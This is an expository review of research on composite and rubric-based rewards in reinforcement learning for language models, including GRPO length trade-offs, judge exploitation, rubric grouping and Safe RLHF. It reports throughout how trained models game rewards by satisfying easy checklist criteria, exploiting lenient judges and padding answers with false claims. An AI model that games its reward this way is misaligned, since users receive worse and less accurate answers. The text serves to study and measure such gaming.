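The timing of a drop in one component can be as informative as its size. In the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Correctness dipped early in training while compliance with the length limit rose, which looks like the model trading one reward for the other. Under GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, when nearly every response was already within the limit and the model had almost no length reward left to gain in exchange. The longest response in each batch was also growing sharply, even though the average length score stayed close to perfect.

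A model that is losing correctness while its worst length violations grow is getting worse on both measures, not trading one for the other. Liu and colleagues call the late decline a partial training collapse and attribute it to inaccurate advantages. The average length score would have missed the growing violations, since a few very long responses hardly change the share that comply. This is a reason to log a maximum or a high percentile along with each mean.

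The final test results show that an average over benchmarks can hide a loss. The GRPO model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, dropped from 29.8% to 23.1%. It improved on two other tests, from 62.0% to 64.5% and from 38.4% to 43.5%, and barely changed on the remaining two. The five-test average was 51.7% before training and 51.8% after. On AIME, the starting model had exceeded the length limit in 91.5% of its responses, so shortening the answers reduced accuracy on the hardest problems, which needed the most tokens.

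Models also often learn to satisfy a format reward early. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *COPO* that a model learns the required format first because it is easier than correct reasoning, and that training can then stall. Their closest experiment trained a model with half a billion parameters on a single score that combined format and correctness: 0 for an unreadable answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 1 for a correct one. Within 40 steps the model formatted its answers reliably but got none of them right, so most groups of sampled answers had no score differences to learn from.

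That experiment supports the claim about order, but it is not an example of compensatory gaming because the model wasn't answering correctly to begin with. The single score is also ambiguous. An average of 0.1 could mean that every answer is readable but wrong, or that a tenth are correct and the rest are unreadable.

Training doesn't always improve the easier component. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call tools with a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, correctness improved as much as with their own method, but the share of correctly formatted test responses fell from 4.7% before training to 0%. With ordinary GRPO, it reached 76.3%. This is likely because only the division had been amplifying the small format reward in groups whose responses all had the same correctness score.

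### When every curve rises

Component logs can look good even as the model gets worse. Moskovitz and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training GPT-2, an early and very small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward component, METEOR, scored how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply. The other scored whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. They trained models on each component alone, with no KL penalty, and tracked a held-out evaluation score.

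In both cases, the evaluation score rose with the component at first, then peaked and fell as the component kept rising. Moskovitz and colleagues call the component's value at the peak its proxy point. Beyond that point, higher component scores go with worse replies, but the component's own curve doesn't show the change.

The proxy point also moves when there is more than one component. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both components. The component values at its highest point differed from the two proxy points they had found separately. To test whether the difference mattered, they trained new models to hold each component at a target value. Targets taken from the joint surface gave better results than the separate proxy points, and better results than the same targets raised or lowered by 10%.

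A developer therefore can't find safe limits for each reward in isolation and assume they hold when the rewards are combined. Stopping the whole run early doesn't solve this either, because one component may pass its useful range while another is still well short of its own. The specific values mean little outside this experiment. The highest point comes from a fitted surface, and no single run reached it. The evaluation score also did not come from human raters.

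### Finding the cause

To test whether one reward component caused another's score to fall, a developer can change the suspect component and keep the rest of the training the same. The simplest change is to remove it. Liu and colleagues did this with a programming model, comparing training on two rewards (passing tests and staying within a length limit) with training on those two plus a third for running without errors. With GRPO, adding the third reward cut the share of programs with errors from 14.1% to 3.9% on one test set. The share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 14.2% to 19.3%. Length violations rose on two of the other three test sets and fell slightly on the last.

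Lowering a component's weight is a less reliable test. Li and colleagues varied the weight of the negative-answer reward from 0.1 to 0.5 in their smaller Qwen model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and only 2% to 3% correct. Someone who saw the same final scores at a lower weight might wrongly conclude that the component was harmless, while someone who stopped the run too soon might think the lower weight had solved the problem.

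Results at one model size or with one reward may not carry over to another. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers, the 4-billion-parameter model kept a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 of correctness-only training, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell to 0.040. With the same weights, the brevity reward again reduced the larger model to nine-token answers. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model changed the share of overlong AIME answers under GRPO by less than half a percentage point.

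Changing the rule for earning a reward had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. This suggests that pressure to be brief had caused some of the lost accuracy, though accuracy remained below the starting model's 55.4%. Ichihara and colleagues tested the scale of the rewards instead. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance and used these fixed values throughout training. Gains in readability then no longer came with losses in accuracy, so the mismatch in scale appears to have caused the trade-off in their Japanese experiments.

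A developer can also train a separate model on each component alone and see what it learns. Li and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They train a probe on each reward for 300 steps from the same starting model, then calculate how far it has moved. They use the reverse KL divergence per token, which averages over text that the probe writes:

Drift = E[log(probe's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)] / average response length

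A reward with an easy shortcut should push the model into behavior it almost never showed before. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the probe's text, captures this. The forward KL divergence averages over the starting model's text and can miss it. Suppose a probe behaves like the starting model 95% of the time and does something new in the other 5%. The forward divergence for a whole response can't exceed −log(0.95), or about 0.05, however strange the new behavior is. The reverse divergence is at least 0.49 if the starting model shows that behavior once in a million responses, and at least 1.18 if once in a trillion.

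In every pair that Li and colleagues tested, the auxiliary reward caused more reverse drift than correctness did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the drift was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. For the 60-millisecond reward, it was 0.69, compared with 0.04 for correctness. The smallest ratio of auxiliary drift to correctness drift was 2.8, for negative answers in the 4-billion-parameter model. Forward divergence gave the wrong order for the brevity pair, with 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. Small ratios deserve caution, because two probes of the correctness reward in this model gave 1.01 and 0.52.

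High drift is a reason to check what a reward is teaching, but it doesn't prove that the reward is harmful. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the drift of a probe that has fully adopted one behavior depends only on how rare that behavior was at the start. Drift would therefore be high for a reward that taught a useful but unfamiliar skill, and low for one that taught a bad habit the starting model already had. Li and colleagues also note that low drift does not guarantee agreement with what the designers want. Restricting drift during combined training did not preserve correctness either. With a weak KL penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model still produced the same nine-token guesses, and a penalty 100 times as strong stopped the collapse only by preventing the model from learning much at all.

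## Checklist rewards tested on criteria kept out of training

A rubric reward is itself a composite, often with about thirty components, one for each criterion. Logging the components shows which criteria the model satisfies according to the judge used in training. It can't show whether a better judge would agree, or whether the answers got worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. Researchers have tested both possibilities by rescoring the same answers with other judges or criteria.

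### How a checklist becomes a reward

Let qₖ be 1 if the judge finds that a response complies with criterion k, by including something the rubric asks for or avoiding something it penalizes, and 0 otherwise. Let wₖ be the criterion's weight, which is negative for penalties. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

R = (|w₁|q₁ + … + |wₙ|qₙ) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

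which runs from 0 to 1. Each criterion pays a fixed share of the total, however hard it is to satisfy and however the response does on the others.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria whose weights add up to 233. Restating that the pain followed the accident earns 8 points, mentioning whiplash or muscle strain earns 7, and listing the urgent warning signs earns 10. A response that does only the first two therefore earns 15 points, while one that lists only the warning signs earns 10. The policy can already restate a prompt almost perfectly, but deciding what is urgent takes clinical reasoning that it may not have. The paper therefore calls the easier criteria the rational target, but presents this as an argument about the reward, not a proof of what training will do.

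As with other composite rewards, criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score on responses that truly satisfy it, minus its average score on those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its nominal weight times this gain, so a criterion that the judge often gets wrong counts for less. With yes-or-no verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37. The reward computed from the judge's raw scores ranked a pair of responses correctly 99.0% of the time when the differences in gain favored the response that satisfied more criteria, and 86.4% when they worked against it. But equalizing the gains reduced the share of groups in the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the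 rescaling magnified the judge's errors on criteria with small gains.

### When the training judge is too generous

Mahmoud and colleagues first kept the criteria fixed and changed the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses on the same criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, compared with 92% for the strong judge.

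Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint, and calculate

Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rate under the weak judge also rose by about 25 percentage points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

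The exploitation rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise without any increase in false credit. Suppose a checkpoint gains 100 points, 39 of them false. If a later checkpoint gains the same 39 false points but only 21 genuine ones, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. A rising rate may therefore mean only that real improvement is running out. A noisy judge would also produce some false new credit even if the policy had stopped changing. The panel's scores help resolve this ambiguity. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, showed a similar pattern with a different grader. The weak-judge model peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the strong-judge model reached 0.319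 and stayed close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 53,447 false credits to find out what the training judges were missing. In 33% of them, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. In another 21%, the response merely touched on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. A developer could use these categories to rewrite criteria, for example by splitting a compound criterion in two.

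In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's errors the policy will exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore build known biases into the judge so they can reproduce the exploitation and identify when it begins.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a simpler measure, the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench's hardest conversations, whose criteria never appeared in training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. At step 600, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the desirable criteria and the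 overclaim fraction was 41.5%, so the stronger judge rejected nearly half of what the training judge had accepted. The training judge rejected criteria that the stronger judge accepted in only 2.5% of cases.

Yang and colleagues note that a judge with a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change with the policy could do this, and they acknowledge that their test doesn't rule it out. Comparisons between models also need similar acceptance rates, because a judge that accepts nothing can't overclaim. Their remedy is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. Dropping about half of the criteria lowered the overclaim fraction from 41.5% to 37.9% in medicine and from 43.4% to 34.7% in science, while the training judge's acceptance rates changed by little more than one percentage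 point. In medicine, the largest gain was on criteria about the user's context, where the stronger judge's pass rate rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. On communication criteria, it rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%. These are single training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

The most extreme false credit goes to responses that omit the required content entirely. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric* and measure it as a share of the rubric's available credit. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as satisfied.

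Fan and Yoon measured how often a judge awards a criterion without the content it requires by deleting content from 1,000 responses. One edit removed everything that satisfied a given criterion, while a control edit removed generic statements and kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the criterion in 82.0% of cases after the first edit and 93.1% after the control. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8% and 95.0% of cases. Another model made the deletions, and any required content it missed would inflate the 82.0% and 69.8% figures. Even so, most of the awards apparently didn't depend on the content they were meant to reward. A developer can run this test on any judge before training with it.

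### A signal that needs no second judge

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose the self-internalization gap, which they calculate from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and compare how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

Gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

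The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the model becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the responses it would write if it saw it. Responses written with the rubric are a useful target because they are much better. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, and never scored responses written without the rubric above 0.38.

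In all four runs, the gap's best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score kept rising to the end of training, or nearly to the end, so a developer watching it would have seen no reason to stop. The gap also correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. This correlation is weaker evidence than the timing of the peaks, because any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly.

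The self-internalization gap uses the rubric as the standard, so it can miss problems the rubric doesn't cover. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though by then judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the final model with the starting model, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

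The judges without the rubric also rated five separate qualities and the response overall, from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

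All three judges gave higher scores only for completeness, and lower scores for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality, although a judge that rates everything at once may not fully separate these qualities. The overall rating also reflects the judges' instructions, since Mahmoud and colleagues told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. A user who wanted every possibility mentioned might weigh the changes differently, though probably not the loss of accuracy.

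On HealthBench the pattern was the same but weaker. Completeness rose by 0.84, conciseness fell by 1.38, and overall quality fell by only 0.24. On 33% of the prompts without ties, the trained model scored higher on the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The figure was 70% on the original test prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria into presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, and absence criteria, which require it to contain no errors or unwanted content. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

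The absence criteria could have done little to restrain the policy. The gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the rubric score on a scale of 100. If the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost about 4.4 points, and its score would still have risen by about 9.

Their actual decline was small, though, and it came entirely from constraints, such as not inventing eligibility rules. Satisfaction of the correctness criteria rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, even though the judges without the rubric rated factual correctness lower. The damage was therefore mostly to qualities that the rubric measured badly or left out, so logging the rubric's criteria would have revealed little of it.

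The trained responses were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Within individual prompts, checkpoints that satisfied more presence criteria also tended to make more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but their error rate per claim was not correlated with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01). This is consistent with the model making more mistakes because it makes more claims, not because each claim is less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They trained each configuration once and did not test whether changing the rubric would prevent the losses.

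### What restores appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with medical rubrics as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the model's responses on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness is its score on the held-out physician criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

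One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria that applied. One of them is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The direction of the change is much better established than its size, which depends on the judge. The drop was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8.2 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement score with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 that physicians averaged with each other. Its agreement was lowest on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57.

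The researchers then varied the training one element at a time. Most of these results average three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
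| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Rewritten groups plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

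Halving the length limit made the responses 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged. They were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, so this control alone doesn't rule out length as the cause. The grouped criteria provide better evidence against length, because they led to longer responses than the halved limit did, and those responses still scored 7.8 points higher on appropriateness.

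A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness. The researchers discount this result because the model had nearly stopped learning, although it kept 1.8 of the 5.5 points gained in coverage. A developer who cared mainly about appropriateness might accept that tradeoff. Combining a weaker penalty of 0.01 with rewritten groups gave a better tradeoff, with 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

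Reweighting the criteria didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and turned criteria that had rewarded needless tests into penalties. Yang and colleagues also tried shifting weight toward criteria that separate the sampled responses, but this raised the average overclaim fraction from 40.4% to 42.2% late in training, in a single run.

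Grouping the criteria did help. The researchers sorted each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests. A group adds its weight to the reward only if the response satisfies every criterion in it. If the criteria are satisfied independently, a small increase in the probability of satisfying one raises the expected reward by that increase times the group's weight times the probability that all the others are satisfied. For a group of five equal criteria with a total weight of 1, the increase is multiplied by 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 if each of the others is satisfied half the time, and by 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 if each is satisfied 90% of the time. Under a weighted sum, it is always multiplied by 0.2. Grouping therefore gives little incentive to satisfy an easy criterion in an otherwise failed group, and the most incentive to satisfy the last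 missing one.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single score recovered 10.7. ProRubric, the paper's own method, recovered 10.8 by rewriting each group as a short paragraph that ends with a condition for failure. Partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. All three methods left more than 60% of the loss in place. The group scores are still added together, and a policy can still score higher by writing more.

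### Testing a reward by editing answers

The same paper includes a test that requires no training. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical questions to imitate what trained models do, and recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Holistic score | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
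| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model could delete its most important advice, name one extra item, and still gain about 6 points overall if the two effects add. It loses no points for naming a needless test because no criterion forbids it. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for naming an item, which is consistent with the improvement in appropriateness after training.

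No reward in the table drops much when the key advice is deleted, not even the one designed to. The researchers attribute the small drop under the weighted sum to the small share of the total that any one criterion carries. Judges may also keep awarding the criterion after the content is gone, as they often did in Fan and Yoon's deletion test. The two papers used different judges, so this remains a guess. A developer could check it by seeing whether the verdict on the relevant criterion changed after the deletion.

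### Missing criteria or the weighted sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to rubrics that leave out important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criterion scores. Other papers also differ on what to fix. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training, while *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) keeps the criteria and changes how they combine, so that a response can't earn credit on one criterion if it fails another that the first depends on.

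Neither missing criteria nor the weighted sum fully explains the drop in appropriateness, since addressing either one reversed part of it. Regrouping the existing criteria raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9 in medicine and recovered 11.4 points in an 8-billion-parameter model. Keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion, which requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness to 34.2. Rewritten groups and the new criterion together raised it to 43.1, a gain of 17.1 points. Their separate gains add up to 19.0, so the two changes seem to correct largely different problems. Appropriateness was still 11 points below the starting model's.

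The experiment with the added criterion has two weaknesses. The added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, so those criteria are a less independent test of the result. It also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the number of groups. The gain shows that a weighted sum can protect a quality that has its own heavily weighted criterion, but not that developers could list in advance every quality that needs protection, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider much harder than listing what a response should contain.

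Holistic scoring is also an imperfect test of the weighted sum. In the editing test, the holistic score fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended a needless test, although nothing in the checklist forbade it. The judge apparently applied its own standards, in effect adding criteria that the checklist lacked. Grouping the unchanged criteria gives a cleaner comparison, and with that method the same edit lowered the score by 1.4 points.

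Errors by the training judge may also explain part of the loss. For the starting model, a judge from the training judge's family accepted 27.5% of all the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. After training with the weighted sum, it accepted about 45%. This share is effectively an overclaim fraction, and it rose while the rubric score improved.

Results outside medicine fit both explanations less well. The researchers repeated the editing test in four fields and compared the results with the change in appropriateness after training. Appropriateness here is the average score on four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user, avoiding redundant material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

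| Field | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Science rubrics require specific steps, such as deriving a threshold energy, so a model can't satisfy them by naming things. Appropriateness still fell, and no method that kept the criteria separate or unchanged recovered more than 3.2 points. Grouping and rewriting the criteria recovered 7.5 points. The case against the weighted sum is weaker here because most of the improvement required new wording.

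It's unclear whether the science answers got worse. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs and the starting model in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model in 15 and the starting model in 151. The trained model's answers covered more, but almost none passed the criterion on redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's. The two judges' preferences apparently differed on whether the extra coverage was worth the length.

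In writing, the weighted sum gave high scores to unrequested material, yet appropriateness improved, and both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. An editing test can therefore identify an incentive, but it can't predict whether following that incentive will do harm. The starting model's appropriateness score was lowest in writing, at 38.9, so writing had the most room to improve of the four fields. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but placement made little difference in a small comparison of the two at similar lengths.

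## Human and model ratings of one quality at a time

Raters can also look for trade-offs without a checklist, by comparing two responses on one quality at a time. They judge which response is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful, and may choose a different response for each. If they only judged which response was better overall, their choice wouldn't show how they weighed helpfulness against safety.

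### Separate questions, prompts and scores

An evaluator can rate the same responses on both qualities, which shows whether a response that gained on one lost on the other. The evaluator can instead use a different set of prompts for each quality, such as ordinary requests to test helpfulness and attempts to provoke harm to test safety. This tests each quality where it matters most, but no response gets both ratings. If neither set contains many borderline requests, a model that starts refusing them may lose no points on either quality.

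The simplest result is a win rate for each quality, the share of comparisons that a model wins. With more than two models, evaluators often convert win rates into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each model gets one number per quality, fitted so that the difference between two models predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A) / 400))

Two models with equal Elo scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred in a comparison. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. The zero point is arbitrary, so an Elo score only places a model relative to the others in the comparison. One model will rank first for harmlessness even if they all give dangerous answers. Points for different qualities aren't interchangeable, so a gain of 100 in harmlessness doesn't cancel a loss of 100 in helpfulness.

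Plotting one quality against the other, with a point for each checkpoint, shows how both changed during training. Suppose a new checkpoint is rated 80 points higher than the old one on harmlessness and 60 points lower on helpfulness. It should win 61% of the harmlessness comparisons between the two and 41% of the helpfulness comparisons. The plot shows this trade, but judging whether a better one was available requires plotting other models, such as ones trained with different reward weights. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison does better on one quality without doing worse on the other.

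### Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) used separate tasks to evaluate Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that answers factual questions with the help of web searches. In the first task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best continuation. Sparrow's preference rate is how often they picked its response over those of two baselines, which had a written prompt but no further training. A rater choosing at random among the three would pick Sparrow a third of the time.

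In the second task, each participant saw one rule, such as a ban on financial advice, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether the attempt had worked. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. Because participants were deliberately trying to cause violations, this rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see one.

Glaese and colleagues also compared simpler versions of the system that couldn't search. Training on preferences alone greatly raised the preference rate, but the model broke more rules. Adding a reward for following the rules lowered the violation rate, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. The version with both had the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred it to the prompted baseline. A trade-off on the plot between preference and rule-following can therefore come from the training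 prompts as well as the reward. The preference ratings may have favored some violations, since many of those raters had never done the rule task and could have picked rule-breaking responses without noticing.

The violation rate is an average over 18 rules, and Sparrow's training didn't help with some of them, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from distressing material.

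Narrow questions also produced more consistent answers than a broad one. In a separate experiment, raters judged the same conversations against specific harm rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on the general rule. Specific rules also directed attackers to problems they might not have thought of, such as financial advice. But at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule revealed harms that no specific rule covered, so it is worth keeping a general question alongside the narrow ones.

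A quality that neither task measures can get worse. Glaese and colleagues scored the model's reliance on stereotypes from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). On one test, the score rose from 0.06 in the prompted baseline to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On ambiguous questions in another test, where the right answer was "I don't know," it rose from 0.05 to 0.10. They attribute much of the second increase to the model abstaining less often.

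Earlier in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described a related design in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters wrote the user's side of a conversation and chose between two responses at each turn. According to Glaese and colleagues, raters picked the better response in sessions on helpfulness and the worse one in sessions on harm. Anthropic then trained a single reward model on all the comparisons, so the reward didn't score the two qualities separately.

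### Two questions about the same response

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness in both the ratings and the training. Crowdworkers first labeled each response safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, even though it complies with a harmful request, and the refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

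Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. If each judgment was a choice between two responses, chance agreement would be 50%, so agreement was 19 and 16.5 points above chance on the separate questions and 11.7 points above it on the overall question. In spot checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

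Part of this advantage may come from better instructions. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could struggle to keep the two qualities apart, and wrote guides with examples to help them. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings measure the right thing, since raters told to pick the longer response would agree almost perfectly. Some disagreement on the overall question is informative, because two careful raters who value safety differently should sometimes prefer different responses. Asking about each quality separately removes that disagreement from the data, but the developer still has to decide how much each quality matters.

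Dai and colleagues also trained a model on the overall preferences. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *PKU-SafeRLHF* with three starting models, using both kinds of ratings for the same responses. The table gives each trained model's win rate over its starting model.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall ratings | Helpfulness, separate ratings | Harmlessness, overall ratings | Harmlessness, separate ratings |
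|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on separate ratings did better in all six comparisons, although for the first model the difference in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. They also used Safe RLHF, while the models trained on overall ratings used ordinary reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the ratings.

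### A sweep of weights as a reference curve

Safe RLHF fits a reward model R to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C to the safety labels and harmlessness rankings. A positive cost means the response is probably harmful. Training maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. It raises the weight on the cost when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below.

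To test whether the adjustable weight helped, Dai and colleagues trained models on the ordinary composite R − νC with seven fixed values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model with the starting model on both qualities. Training with the two lowest or three highest weights over-optimised one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF still improved both qualities more.

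The sweep is useful beyond the method it was meant to test. It traces the curve of results that a fixed-weight composite can achieve, so a developer can see whether a new model lies beyond that curve or has only moved along it. It also provides a baseline for measuring how much helpfulness is lost to safety training, since a weight of 0.01 is close to training on helpfulness alone.

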